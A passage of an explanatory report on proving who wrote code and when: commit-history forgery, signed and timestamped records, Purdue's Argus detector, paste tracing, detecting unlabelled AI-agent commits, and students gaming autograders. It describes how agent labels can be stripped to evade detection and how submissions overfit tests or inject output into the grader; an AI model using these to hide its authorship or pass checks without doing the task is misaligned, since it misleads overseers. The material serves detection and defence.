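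A judge can't use low agreement with the real history to identify a reconstructed one, because calculating the agreement index requires the real history, which the judge doesn't have. Developers also divide the same change differently, so an unusual grouping doesn't prove that a history was reconstructed. Containment can be measured without the real history, but the best agent scored almost the same as the developers on it (0.917 against 0.922). That comparison covers only the 151 episodes with suitable tests.

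So a judge who sees a neat series of commits that fit together can conclude that somebody organised the change, but not that anybody wrote it gradually. Durai prefers logs in which each commit adds one understandable piece, which is close to what Lin and colleagues asked the agents to produce from finished code.

Rewritten histories may still lack the abandoned attempts that real work usually contains, such as a function that a developer adds on Friday and deletes on Saturday. The agents in the benchmark could only distribute lines that were part of the overall change, so their histories contain no such attempts. This is weak evidence of forgery, however, because honest developers often remove abandoned attempts when they tidy up, and a forger could ask an agent to invent a few.

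The benchmark also omits much of what a forger would have to do. Lin and colleagues excluded changes of more than 2,000 lines, and no agent had to divide a whole project, make up dates or deceive anyone. The better agents still did fairly well on difficult episodes, where GPT-5.4's agreement fell only to 0.414, compared with 0.120 for Kimi.

### Records that the submitter cannot edit

If a commit history can be copied, redated or created after the work was done, a judge needs evidence from outside it. Six kinds of record can help, but most of them require someone to act before the work begins.

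| Record | What it proves | What it doesn't prove | Who must set it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform activity log | Which account pushed, force-pushed or deleted a branch, and when | Who wrote the code, or what happened before the first push | The platform keeps it; organisers must make teams use one repository from the start |
| Push time | A commit existed by this time | How long it had existed | The platform keeps it; organisers must ask for regular pushes |
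| Continuous-integration run | A certain version was on the server at this time and passed or failed certain checks | Who wrote it, or whether the checks were any good | Staff or the team, before work starts |
| Independent archive | What a public repository contained on the day of a visit | What happened between visits | The archive, or organisers who make their own copies |
| Signed commit | The holder of a secret key approved exactly this commit | Who wrote the code, or whether the dates are true | Each participant creates a key; organisers can make signing compulsory |
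| Trusted timestamp | An outside service had a record of the commit by this time | Who wrote it, or how long it had existed | Staff or participants, before work starts |

These records can show only that code existed by a certain time, while a hackathon judge wants to know that it did not exist before the event. Organisers could announce a random word at the opening and require it in the first commit. This would prove that the team made that commit after the announcement, but not that it wrote the code then, because it could add the word to a project it finished last year.

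Frequent push records help more, because a copied project that arrives complete on Saturday morning will stand out if teams have to push every two hours. A dishonest team could still submit its old project in parts, but it would have to keep pushing them throughout the event. *Cheatathon*'s random intervals would be useless, because the server records when each push arrives.

The activity log also shows who did something more reliably than the commit history does. Sharma, Karmakar and colleagues (2025), in *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub*, explain that GitHub matches a commit to an account by the email address in it, without checking that the account's owner made the commit. A student can therefore commit under the name of a teammate who did nothing, and anyone who asks MLH's question about whether everyone is contributing will wrongly conclude that they are. The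 activity log records the account that was logged in when the push happened. Sharma and colleagues recommend using GitHub's Events API, a feed of such actions, to determine who a commit belongs to. This can also give the wrong answer, since one member of a team may push everybody's work from a shared laptop.

A commit's signature is a code that the signer's computer produces from the commit using a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it. The signature covers the files, the parent commits, the message, and the names and dates, so nobody else can change these without making it invalid. But a student who invents a history can sign every commit in it, and the signatures will be valid.

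The time at which GitHub checks the signature does help, because it is in effect the time of the push. GitHub's *About commit signature verification* explains that GitHub verifies a signed commit when it arrives and stores a timestamped record that nobody can edit. Readers can see this time by pointing at the "Verified" badge, according to GitHub's *Persistent commit signature verification is generally available* (2024).

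A missing signature means very little. Sharma and colleagues examined 399,520 commits pushed to 60 popular repositories, excluding bots and commits made on GitHub's website, and found valid signatures on only 9.65%. Signed commits can also lose their signatures, because one of GitHub's ways of merging a pull request creates new, unsigned versions of them. Instructors who want signatures have to require them and teach students how to make them.

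**Trusted timestamps** come from an outside service that records a commit's hash along with the time. Gitsign, a tool for signing commits, comes close to this. *Git Hash Chain Malleability* (Ginesin, 2026) describes how Gitsign enters each signed commit in Rekor, a public log that people can add to but not delete from. The entry would survive even if the team deleted the repository. The paper also shows that the same signed content can exist under two different hashes, both marked "Verified" on GitHub, so a judge should compare the contents of commits as well as their hashes. The existence of a second hash doesn't let anyone change the files, names or dates under a valid signature.

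**Continuous integration** runs show whether the program worked at the time, which the other records don't. A series of runs in which more and more tests pass is fairly good evidence of progress, if the staff wrote the tests and the team can't change them. But the runs don't reliably expose rewriting. Rapaport and colleagues point out that such services often download a fresh copy of a repository each time, which leaves no old version to compare. A judge can instead check the logs of old runs by hand against the current history. If a commit in the logs is missing from the history, somebody has replaced or removed it.

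The Software Heritage archive is too slow for a weekend event, but organisers can imitate it by creating every team's repository at the opening and having a script copy all of them each hour. Participants only have to push regularly. The copies don't depend on the platform's log, and they preserve whatever a team later replaces. Organisers should keep them private, because some will contain passwords that a team has since removed.

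Hourly copies of a student's code can't reveal that the student is retyping last year's project from a second screen. More frequent records, such as an automatic commit each time the student compiles the program, would at least show how the code got into the file.

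## A course that commits students' work automatically

Purdue University keeps such a record in its second programming course, which teaches C. Students write their programs on a university server. When they type "make", the server automatically compiles the program, runs it against hidden tests and commits the code to a Git repository on the same server. Staff tell students in class that this happens. In spring 2026 the course's 7,769 submissions came with 381,748 commits, about 49 each.

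Automatic commits give students much less opportunity for forgeries like UmbraTrail's or *Cheatathon*'s, because the history is already on the server by the time a student might want to change it.

*Argus* (Racovan, May and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that searches these histories for signs that a language model wrote the code. The researchers developed and used it in spring 2026, then ran it on anonymised data from the spring offerings of 2020 and 2022 to 2025. The same instructor taught all six offerings, including 2026, with similar assignments.

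### How Argus computes its score

Argus checks every commit for C features that the course doesn't teach and habits of style that don't match the course's conventions. One indicator is the keyword "inline", a hint for the compiler to copy a function's code to wherever the program calls it. This can save a little time in large programs but is pointless in homework. Language models use it often because they learned from professional code. A cruder indicator is an accidentally pasted comment that names a language model.

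Each indicator has a weight. To set the weights, the staff gave old assignments to current models and noted which features turned up in the answers. Argus then makes two corrections for what the rest of the class is doing. Put roughly, an indicator adds

w × (n − b) / ρ

to the score, where w is its weight, n is how often it appears in the student's code, b is the count at the 10th percentile of the class, and ρ is the share of students who use it.

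In an invented class of 500, 25 students use "inline" although nobody needs it. The baseline b is 0 and ρ is 25/500 = 0.05, so a student who uses it twice gets 2w/0.05 = 40w. If 250 students used it, two uses would add only 4w. If the assignment required two inline functions, nearly everyone would have two, so the baseline would be 2 and those two uses would add nothing.

Two further components depend on time. For one of them, Argus compares the time between a student's first commit and final submission with a threshold based on the average length of the class's programs. A short time can mean that the student pasted in a finished solution, or that they planned the program on paper first, since Argus only measures from the first compile.

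The other component is the burst, a commit with at least 30 new lines, added at a rate of 15 or more a minute. For example, if a student compiles at 20:00 and again at 20:02, and the second commit has 36 new lines, the rate is 18 lines a minute and Argus records a burst.

The threshold is close to the limit of steady typing. Davalos and Zhang (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?*, found a median of 176 milliseconds between keystrokes in records from a 2019 programming course. A student typing at that pace without pausing would produce about 340 characters a minute, or fewer than 14 lines of 25 characters. Many lines in a C program hold only a brace, though, so a fast typist could exceed 15 lines a minute. Argus captures the code only when the student compiles it, so a pasted block of 60 lines does not count as a burst if the last compile was ten minutes earlier, because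 the average is then six lines a minute.

### What the final version leaves out

Argus also charts how a student's score changed over an assignment. If the score is high while the student is working and falls sharply just before the deadline, Racovan and colleagues treat this as a sign of concealment. In their experience, it usually means the student was removing code that might look suspicious.

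Each commit contains whatever was in the file when the student compiled it, including any function the student later deleted. A grader with only the final submission would not see that deleted code. Racovan and colleagues often found more indicators in the intermediate versions than in the final one.

A falling score can have an innocent explanation. A student who learned C elsewhere may write in their own style first and adapt the code to the course's conventions before handing it in. Racovan and colleagues don't report how many sharp drops they looked into or how many were harmless, so staff should treat a drop as a reason to read the deleted code.

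### Six years of scores

Argus processed 3,893 student-semesters (one student in one semester) and 42,695 submissions. Racovan and colleagues averaged each student's scores over the semester's 13 assignments and compared the averages with results in written, supervised exams.

| Spring | Mean score | Correlation with exam results |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1.1 | 0.161 |
| 2022 | 0.5 | near zero |
| 2023 | 2.0 | near zero |
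| 2024 | 1.8 | −0.244 |
| 2025 | 4.2 | −0.450 |
| 2026 | 11.9 | −0.537 |

Across all offerings, students with an average score from 0 to 4 got 73.6% in their exams. Those from 15 to 19 got 60.0%, and those above 50 got 42.5%.

In 2026, course staff also reviewed by hand the 300 students with the highest scores overall, plus anyone in the top 150 for a single assignment. Three reviewers judged each student independently, then met to agree, and gave students "extreme benefit of the doubt". They flagged 267 of the 584 students who had taken the first midterm, or 45.7%. They found enough evidence to pursue all but four of the students with the 150 highest scores. Some of those four had copied text from the assignment description into their files, which produced bursts. Others used features the course hadn't taught so consistently that they had probably programmed before.

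Reviewers decided half the cases in about 90 seconds or less, mostly by looking at what Argus had highlighted, and each spent about eight hours in total. Without the tool, reading one student's repository took ten minutes or more. The time saved makes review feasible in a course of this size.

### Testing the inference

The strongest evidence for Argus is that mean scores were close to zero in 2020 and 2022, before most students had access to capable coding assistants. If the tool mostly flagged ordinary student habits, it would have flagged them in those years too. Even with a low mean, it could have badly misjudged a few students. The highest scores in earlier offerings were between 40 and 45, several times the 2026 average.

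The mean later rises from 1.1 to 11.9, but it isn't a direct measure of how many students used AI, and Racovan and colleagues don't break it down. If Argus simply divides by the share of students who use an idiom, the class mean doesn't rise when the idiom spreads to more students. In the invented class, 25 students with 40w each and 250 students with 4w each both give an average of 2w. The increase would then have to come from students using more of these idioms or using them more often, or from bursts and short spans.

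The change in the exam correlation is more informative. In 2020 it was slightly positive, though the pandemic meant there was only one midterm to base it on. One likely reason is that the few students who used untaught features were experienced programmers, who also did well in exams. By 2026 the students with high scores were doing badly in exams, so prior experience can't explain most of the high scores.

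Exam results are still indirect evidence. A correlation of −0.537 means that the score accounts for about 29% of the variation in exam results (0.537² ≈ 0.29). Racovan and colleagues found that results fell as the number of flagged assignments rose, from 69.4% for students with one to 54.4% for those with eight or more. This fits their view that relying on AI reduces learning, but weak students may also be more likely to use AI, and they would have done worse in exams anyway.

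The exams are even less useful for deciding about one student, because a low score doesn't show that somebody else wrote the homework. Flagged students averaged 61.9% and the others 73.5%, so many flagged students almost certainly did better than many unflagged ones.

The figure of four out of 150 is how often the reviewers disagreed with Argus, not a false-positive rate, and they were working down its ranking with its evidence in front of them. Racovan and colleagues don't report how many of the 267 students admitted to using AI or how the university decided their cases. A better test would be to mix in repositories from 2020 without telling the reviewers, because if they flagged any student from that year for using a language model, they would almost certainly be wrong.

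The ranking also meant that some of the 317 students whom the reviewers did not flag never had a review, so the true share of AI users could be higher than 45.7%. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Prompt and punishment* describes a 2026 networking course at Seoul National University that avoided this problem because the professor interviewed everyone. There, 36 of the 62 students admitted to using AI against the rules, 25 of them before the interviews. That result makes a figure of nearly half at Purdue believable, although the course and country were different.

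### Sudden changes and pasted code

Before ChatGPT, students who wanted a finished solution copied one from a website or paid someone to write it. Researchers were already looking for the sudden changes this leaves in a student's code history. *Detecting Possible Cheating In Programming Courses Using Drastic Code Change* (Alzahrani and Vahid, 2022) used logs from zyBooks, an online textbook platform that Vahid co-founded. The platform can save a student's code at every run.

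In Alzahrani and Vahid's main example, a student has to find the largest of three numbers. The program grows normally over four runs but doesn't handle equal numbers. In the fifth run the variables have new names, the braces are gone and the method is different, because the student has given up and copied a solution from the web. The detector compares each run with the one before and scores their similarity from 0 to 1. It treats a score of 0.8 or less as a drastic change, and Alzahrani and Vahid suggest that instructors look at cases of 0.5 or less. An "initial leap" is a first run with more than half as many lines as the student's first version with full marks.

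Alzahrani and Vahid report that the detector found every drastic change in their tests and raised no false alarms. The tests were small, with 20 artificial and 30 real histories for each of two assignments, and they judged the detector by whether a person looking at the code would also call the change drastic. For one assignment, they chose ten real histories with drastic changes, ten without and ten with big changes that weren't drastic, to see whether the detector could tell the two apart. But when they inspected the code, they counted 20 of the 30 histories as drastic, so the test shows little about whether the detector can make that distinction. The tests did not measure whether the students had cheated.

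Alzahrani and Vahid then ran the detector on all 670 students who did the two assignments in autumn 2019. About 32% made an initial leap, and 5% made a drastic change later. They write in the abstract that they manually confirmed these as cheating, but they write in the body of the paper that some of the initial leaps may come from students who wrote their code in a different editor and pasted it into zyBooks. The second account is more plausible, since a log that starts with a nearly finished program can't show where the program came from. An instructor who relied on the abstract could have accused more than 200 students of cheating.

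The frequency of such jumps probably depends on where students normally write their code. In the 2019 course that Davalos and Zhang used as a baseline, which logged 5.1 million keystrokes, only 0.2% of traces contained a single insertion of more than 100 characters. Alzahrani and Vahid suggest giving students points for doing all their work in the platform's own editor, which would make a later jump more meaningful.

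Vahid, Pang and Denzler (2024), in *Towards Comprehensive Metrics for Programming Cheat Detection*, combined jumps with other signs, such as high marks for very little time spent and a style that changes from one program to the next. They contacted students without accusing them and asked about their code. A few had learned the untaught techniques from earlier programming and could explain them easily. Over three terms with about 300 students, Vahid and colleagues sanctioned 30, all of whom eventually admitted to cheating. Those admissions are more direct evidence than Purdue's exam results, but Vahid and colleagues don't report how many innocent students they questioned.

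### An editor that traces each paste

Logs of runs or compiles can show that code appeared suddenly, but not where it came from. McDonald, Robertson and Peruma (2025), in *PasteTrace*, modified a programming editor for beginners so that it records every edit, including each paste. The editor also adds invisible characters to any code a student copies. These identify the computer and the project, so if a classmate pastes the code into their own copy of the editor, the log shows whose it was. PasteTrace logs any paste without these characters as coming from outside and reports outside pastes of more than three lines as plagiarism.

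McDonald and colleagues tested it in two courses at the University of Hawai'i. They set difficult assignments, put solutions online where students could find them and explicitly allowed copying. Students took part anonymously for extra credit and said afterwards whether they had copied, which gave the researchers better evidence of actual copying than most studies have.

PasteTrace caught 15 of the 16 copied submissions. The student it missed had followed a video and typed the program out by hand. MOSS, a widely used program that compares submissions with one another, caught at most nine, because it can only find copying when two students hand in similar code. At Purdue, MOSS found only two or three suspicious pairs per assignment in 2026.

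PasteTrace wrongly flagged one of the four clearly honest submissions as plagiarism. The student had pasted in a large part of their own earlier project, then spent about eight hours over a week or so debugging and improving it. McDonald and colleagues judged the work legitimate from the complete log, which recorded 767 edits after the paste.

PasteTrace keeps its log in a hidden comment inside the program file that the student hands in, so the log is not an external record by the previous section's standard. Purdue's commits are less detailed but safer in this respect because they are on the university's server.

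### Real records of copied work

Even a log that nobody can edit doesn't show where the code a student types came from. The log for the student with the video was accurate, and the student did type every line. Davalos and Zhang point out that someone who retypes AI-written code at a natural pace would escape any check based only on timing.

More detailed records don't solve this. Condrey (2026), in *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection*, concludes that typing rhythm can confirm that a person was at the keyboard but not that the person composed the text. Software can also imitate the rhythm. A threshold strict enough to stop about four in ten of the most realistic imitations would have rejected 16.3% of honest writers. (Condrey studied essays, not code, and works for a company called Writerslogic.)

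Argus has some protection because it doesn't depend on timing alone. Retyping a program removes the burst but keeps the inline functions. But a student can ask a language model to use only what the course has taught. Racovan and colleagues did not test Argus on students who were trying to avoid it, and their results come from the tool's first semester of use, when students had little chance to learn what it looked for.

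### The cost of a false accusation

Because collaboration with AI is often allowed, Davalos and Zhang tried to distinguish it from delegation, in which a student pastes in a whole solution and changes a few details. They had records of 219 programming sessions, some with AI suggestions and some without, but no records of real delegation, so they simulated 150 cases. Their classifier recognised nearly all the simulated cases and mistook one of the 219 real sessions for delegation (0.46%). They designed the simulated behaviour themselves, so students who delegate in other ways may be harder to catch.

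If all of Purdue's 7,769 submissions in spring 2026 had been honest, an error rate of 0.46% would have meant about 36 false flags. That rate is very uncertain because it is based on one error in 219, and its 95% confidence interval would allow anything from one false flag to nearly 200. The share of flags that are wrong also depends on how common delegation is. If students had delegated 1% of the submissions and the classifier had caught them all, about 78 flags would have been correct and 35 false, so nearly one flag in three would have been wrong. If they had delegated 45%, fewer than one flag in 100 would have been wrong.

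This is why Davalos and Zhang insist that a flag can only start a conversation. They list several honest ways to produce a timeline that looks like delegation, including dictation, working offline and pasting in an instructor's template.

Two cases in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside college AI cheating wars* (2026) resemble Argus's main indicators, although neither involved code. A lawyer who represents students said a professor failed one of them for using a mathematical formula he had not taught. The student had learned it in a different class, and the F was removed only after the law firm intervened. A UCLA student faced questions about the short editing times in her documents. She said she had drafted the work in a notes app and pasted it in on the day it was due.

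*Grappling with homework scams, US universities shun AI detectors* (The Straits Times) reports that such accusations can damage a student's record and career, and that some students have sued. A growing number of universities, including Yale and Cornell, have banned or discouraged using AI text detectors as the main evidence of cheating, according to the same article. A commit history is better evidence than a text detector's result because a student can go through it with the instructor and explain what happened at 20:02. A student in a Yale programming course told Yale Daily News (2025) that it was unclear how anyone could prove their innocence. A complete history gives an honest student evidence, as it did for the student with 767 edits.

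Tricia Bertram Gallant, who directs academic integrity at UC San Diego, told the Los Angeles Times that students who say they were "falsely accused" may really mean that the university had no proper procedure or didn't follow it. She has a point about procedure, but when a student fails a course for knowing a formula, the university has also got the facts wrong.

Racovan and colleagues argue that staff should accept some missed cases, because a missed case harms only that student's learning while a false accusation can have lasting consequences. This understates the harm of missed cases, since undetected copying also devalues the grades of students who did the work. But false accusations do seem worse, and they also affect students who are never accused. A student at UC San Diego appealed after losing half his marks on a mathematics assignment because his explanations were unusually detailed.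 He told the Los Angeles Times that he now makes his explanations "a little bit more careless and unprofessional". A tool that penalises language features the course hasn't taught gives programming students a similar reason to hide what they know.

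## Recognising commits by AI agents once the label is removed

Purdue's staff had to infer AI use from the code because students who break a rule seldom declare it, but many coding agents declare their involvement by default. According to *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of how developers on GitHub have adopted agents, the agent usually names itself as co-author in a trailer at the end of the commit message, and the developer remains the main author. Less often, the agent commits through its own account.

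Anyone with a list of these names can search for them, and the matches are reliable. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) searched for agents' names among commit authors and co-authors and found 48,563 commits. A manual check of 500 found no errors. But *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) warns that searching for a company's name anywhere in a login would mislabel human employees whose logins end in "-openai" as agents.

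### Labels are optional

A missing label is much weaker evidence than a present one, because users can often change or remove labels. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, give three examples. Claude Code lets users replace its label with any text. Cursor lets users and administrators turn its label off. In Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's editor, the default for naming Copilot as co-author changed in three consecutive releases, so the number of labelled commits could rise or fall without any change in how much people use the agent.

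People who turn a label off aren't necessarily hiding anything. The user who posted *Allow disabling "Made-with: Cursor" commit trailer* on Cursor's forum wanted plain commit messages and pointed out that some teams forbid mentioning AI tools in them.

Other agents leave almost no labels to remove. Commits by OpenAI's Codex appear under the developer's own GitHub login, and fewer than 2% carry any marker, according to *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026).

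The true share of agent work is known for one project. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes how language models wrote a mathematical proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Language-model sessions produced all 2,778 commits, but only 788 (28.4%) name an agent. At first, the agents ran on the developers' own computers and committed under whatever name was set in Git. A researcher who counted labels would have credited people with more than 70% of the commits, even though nobody was trying to deceive anyone.

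### A test on nearly eight million commits

Horikawa and colleagues wanted to know whether a program could recognise agent commits without the label. They collected 7,837,946 commits from 1,226 established public repositories over three 15-month periods: before AI assistants, after assistants but before agents, and from June 2025 to August 2026, when agents were available.

The last period contains 169,761 commits with a label from one of five agents: Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Devin and Google's Jules. Claude Code accounts for 83% of them. The other 2.65 million commits count as "human", which only means the researchers found no AI label and no sign of an ordinary bot.

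They then masked the labels by deleting lines that credit an agent, links to the tools and the vendors' standard phrases, and by replacing any remaining tool names with a placeholder. They also tested every detector on repositories absent from its training data, so that it could not score well just by learning which projects use agents a lot.

A detector gives each commit a score, and Horikawa and colleagues report several measures of how good the scores are:

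- **ROC AUC** is the probability that a randomly chosen agent commit gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged commits that really are agent commits. It depends on how high a score has to be before the detector raises a flag.
- **Recall** is the share of all agent commits that the detector flags.

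The best detector on the full test set uses the words in the commit message and the code change, giving more weight to rare words. It ranks commits fairly well, with an AUC of 0.859, but its precision is only 0.332 at a recall of 0.497. On a smaller sample, a large language model was not clearly better. OpenAI's gpt-6-sol, given 16 labelled examples, reached an AUC of 0.802, compared with 0.799 for the word-based detector.

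### Why two flags in three fall on unlabelled commits

The precision is so much lower than the AUC because agent commits are rare. They make up 5.9% of the test set, so 10,000 typical commits include 590 by agents and 9,410 others. The detector flags 49.7% of the agent commits, or about 293. The published figures imply that it also flags about 6.3% of the others, which sounds like a small error rate but comes to about 590 commits. The precision is then

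293 / (293 + 590) ≈ 0.33.

Of every 100 flagged commits, about 67 never had an agent label.

If agents had made half of the 10,000 commits and the detector's error rates stayed the same, it would flag about 2,485 agent commits and 315 others, a precision of 89%. Earlier work on whole pull requests, such as *AgenTag* (2026), compared agents with humans in equal numbers, which makes a detector look much more useful than it would be on GitHub. A course where half the students use agents would be closer to that even split, but Horikawa and colleagues did not test their detectors on student code.

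A detector can also appear to improve just because an agent's commits become more common. Horikawa and colleagues trained a detector on commits from June 2025 and left it unchanged. Its precision for Claude Code later rose from 0.028 to 0.320, while Claude Code's share of the test commits grew from 0.3% to 10.8%. The detector did not get better at ranking the commits, and it found at most 9.1% of Claude Code's commits in any month.

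Some of the 67 unlabelled commits may be agent work. Codex is a likely source, because the study left it out of the agent group and its unmarked commits would have been counted as "human". Suppose that agents wrote 5% of the 9,410 unlabelled commits, or about 470, and that the detector caught half of them. Then about 235 of the 590 apparent false alarms would be correct, and the true precision would be about 60%, which still means four wrong flags in ten. Nobody knows how many of the unlabelled commits are by agents, but Horikawa and colleagues plan to inspect high-scoring "human" commits by hand, which should give a better idea.

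### Long messages and large changes

In a typical repository, Claude Code's median commit message has 73 words, and the median human message has 10. Most of the detectors' success comes from differences like this one:

| What the detector uses | ROC AUC | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the message and the code change | 0.859 | 0.332 |
| Words in the message only | 0.859 | 0.320 |
| Words in the code change only | 0.716 | 0.146 |
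| 32 measurements of the message, files and code | 0.792 | 0.184 |
| Message length, lines changed and files changed | 0.789 | – |

Ignoring the code makes almost no difference to the word-based detector. Three simple counts also rank commits nearly as well as 32 measurements, some of which describe coding style. (Horikawa and colleagues had dropped measurements that overlapped with others, to make the results easier to interpret. With all of them the AUC was 0.853.)

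They also compared each agent commit with a human one from the same repository, month and language, with a message and code change of similar size. For Claude Code, the AUC of the word-based detector fell from 0.860 to 0.600. When the detector used only the code change, its AUC was 0.533, barely better than guessing. Copilot was easier to recognise, at 0.737.

So the detectors mostly depend on surface markers. A submitter could remove much of the signal by asking the agent for short messages and small commits, or by writing the messages themselves. The study did not test deliberate evasion, but its comparison of similar-sized commits suggests that little of the signal would remain.

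Because of the same dependence, such a detector can mistake a careful developer who explains every change in 70 words for Claude Code. Human commits are also becoming more like the agents'. The median human message grew from seven words before AI assistants to nine in the latest period, and the median change from 16 lines to 21. A detector trained with human commits from 2023 and 2024 reached an AUC of 0.841, but only 0.792 with human commits from the agents' own period.

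Masking can also miss less obvious traces of the label, and a detector with a very high score may simply be picking these up. Copilot's cloud agent lists the person who gave it the task as co-author, so its commits have a co-author trailer even after the word "Copilot" is removed. In a sample, 85% of Copilot's messages had such a trailer, compared with 6% of human ones. When Horikawa and colleagues left these trailers and Copilot's "Initial plan" lines in the text, the AUC for Copilot on commits of similar size rose from 0.737 to 0.907.

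### New agents and changing habits

A detector will have to classify commits by agents that didn't exist when it was trained. To simulate this, Horikawa and colleagues removed one agent at a time from the training data, along with every repository in which it appeared. The word-based detector's AUC for Claude Code fell to 0.524. The detector with the simpler measurements did better, with an AUC of 0.702, but with a threshold chosen on the other four agents it found only 0.5% of Claude Code's commits, or about 700 of 141,034. Cursor, Devin and Jules were easier to recognise when left out of the training data, with AUCs of at least 0.893, but there were few data on them, with only 75 commits from Devin.

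Commits from agents in the training data also change over time. The detector trained on data from June 2025 had an AUC of 0.83 for Copilot in July 2025 and 0.61 the following May, then recovered to 0.78 by August without retraining. The likely reason is a change in how Copilot's work reached the main branch. The share of its commit messages with an "Initial plan" line dropped from 26.3% in February to 8.8% in April and later recovered. Anyone using the detector to track Copilot's popularity might have reported a fall in use that hadn't occurred.

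### Recording the agent's work as it happens

Horikawa and colleagues describe a dispute over a pull request that added 8,770 lines to an open-source media player. The maintainer closed the request because it looked AI-generated, and the contributor replied that AI had only helped with autocompletion. More than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment, but the commits had no agent label, and no detector or other available evidence can show who was right.

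They conclude that detectors can help decide which commits to review first, but that tools have to record, when a commit is made, who wrote it. They recommend that projects require a declaration and check for it automatically, and that agent makers use signed commit data instead of an optional trailer. An automatic check can catch a missing declaration but not a false one. In the Brazilian course, for example, a student could have written "none" for a commit by an agent.

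Several schemes from 2026 record more than a name. The most complete one already in use is GitHub's, which covers only Copilot's cloud agent. Since March 2026, each of that agent's commits has had a permanent link to the log of the session that produced it, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026). The commits are also signed, according to GitHub's documentation. The link and signature together are good evidence that Copilot made the commit, and of who asked for it and how the work went. They don't help identify code that a student copied from another tool and committed under their own name.

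Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is a draft format, meant for all tools, that marks each range of lines as human, AI, mixed or unknown and can link it to the conversation that produced it. Cognition, the company behind Devin, lists Cloudflare, Vercel and Google Jules among the format's supporters in a post also titled *Agent Trace* (2026). The format has no signature field and leaves storage to each tool, so anyone who can edit the record can change "ai" to "human" unless the tool adds its own protection.

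Git AI, now part of OpenAI, has agents report the lines they write and attaches the result to the commit as a Git note. Its documentation calls "detecting" AI code an anti-pattern, since the agent can already report what it wrote. But the tool counts lines that a person edits between agent runs as human-written, presumably including code pasted from a chatbot in a browser. An earlier version of the documentation also warned that automatic formatting could cause AI-written lines to be counted as human-written.

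Entire, which Dohmke launched in February (*Hello Entire World*, 2026), saves the whole conversation with the agent. A transcript can show things that a label can't, such as whether the student or the agent suggested DeliveryFast's filler. A trailer links the commit to its transcript, so the link can survive when a developer tidies the history (Scarlett, *The Entire CLI*, 2026). However, the transcripts are not an external record, because Entire stores them by default on a separate branch of the same repository, and users can turn off the recording or delete the data.

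*Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes using a separate program to collect an AI agent's session logs. When somebody makes a commit, the program signs a statement containing the hashes of the commit and every log, so any later change to a log would show. A further check blocks commits without a valid statement. Kainan and Hershman, who work at the software company JFrog, have published the design but no results from using it. They acknowledge that a signature doesn't prove that the record includes every session or that its claims are true. The agent can't reach the logs or the signing key, but a student who controls the computer could start another agent whose logs the program doesn't collect.

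The TRACE standard, unrelated to the grading tool of the same name, uses hardware to confirm which software ran and which policies applied (*Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*, Infosecurity Magazine). This makes the record harder to forge, but Kainan and Hershman point out that it doesn't connect the run to a particular commit.

All these schemes can provide evidence that an agent worked on something, but they can't prove that no agent did, because a student can retype an answer from another device. They are therefore more useful in courses that allow agents and grade how students direct them than in courses that ban agents.

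Complete transcripts also create a privacy problem. Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, examined 45 real agent sessions and found strings that looked like passwords or keys in 16. Entire removes the secrets it detects, but warns that it may miss some and that anyone can read the transcripts if the repository is public. Keeping only a summary would expose less, but *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) reports that AI-written summaries in one scientific software project shortened or obscured the agent's decisions. A course that wants to grade those decisions would have to keep the full transcripts and restrict who can read them.

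## Student programs that pass an autograder without solving the task

Many programming courses rely on an autograder to check whether a program works, but a program can pass the tests without doing the task. A record of who wrote the program doesn't show whether it works either.

*Smart Like a Fox* (Kratzke, 2019) describes how students in two first-semester Java courses at Lübeck University of Applied Sciences in Germany got programs past an autograder without solving the task. The courses together had 192 students, and the Virtual Programming Lab (VPL) graded every assignment automatically. The study began when Kratzke happened to notice a line in an unfinished submission that printed the settings of the computer running the grader. The line did nothing for the assignment and was gone from the final version, which suggested that somebody was exploring how the grading worked.

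VPL kept every version of every submission, which the students didn't know. Over the semester, Kratzke inspected 570 of the 3,344 submissions. Each week he picked those with the most grading runs, the most versions or a sudden jump to full marks, those with unusually many conditions, and those with commands that had no place in the assignment. He added ten at random. He found 105 cases of four patterns:

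| Pattern | Cases | Example | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | 66 | A list of the tested inputs and their answers | Randomised or held-out tests |
| Evasion | 31 | An ordinary loop where the assignment requires another technique | Inspecting the parsed program |
| Redirection | 6 | A method that calls the teacher's solution | Restricting what submitted code may call |
| Injection | 2 | Output aimed at the component that records the grade | Keeping the grader apart from submitted code |

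These numbers don't show how common each pattern is, because Kratzke chose most of the sample for looking suspicious. Picking submissions with many conditions was especially good at finding overfitting, which may be why overfitting is the most common pattern in the table. He estimates that about 15% of students used such tricks, but warns against drawing conclusions about frequency from the study, and that warning should outweigh the estimate. The incentive was also modest, since solving more than half of the assignments only qualified a student for a test that could earn a bonus in the exam.

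### Memorised answers

Kratzke's running example is a method that counts how often a character occurs in a text, ignoring case. In the assignment's sample calls, "a" occurs once in "Abc", "x" doesn't occur in "ABC", and "!" occurs three times in "!!!". An overfitted solution lists the tested inputs with their answers and returns 42 for everything else. It passes those tests but returns 42 for "a" in "banana", where the correct count is 3.

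Students could copy the answers because VPL's reports showed them the inputs and the expected results. Hiding the tests is one defence, but Kratzke objects that students should always know why they lost points. Limiting the number of "return" statements to prevent a long list of answers doesn't work either, because a student can combine several cases into one long condition.

He recommends giving a substantial share of the points for randomised tests, which use new inputs on every run and so make a memorised list useless. The grader can still show a student which input failed, because the same input is unlikely to come up again.

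Purely random inputs make poor tests, however. Suppose the grader generates a text of five random lower-case letters and a random letter to count. The letter is missing from the text with probability (25/26)⁵ ≈ 0.82, so a program that always returns 0 would pass about 82% of the tests. Kratzke advises generating inputs from patterns, such as boundary cases, that target likely mistakes. For this assignment, the patterns could include empty text, repeated letters and mixed upper and lower case.

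### Submissions that reach into the grader

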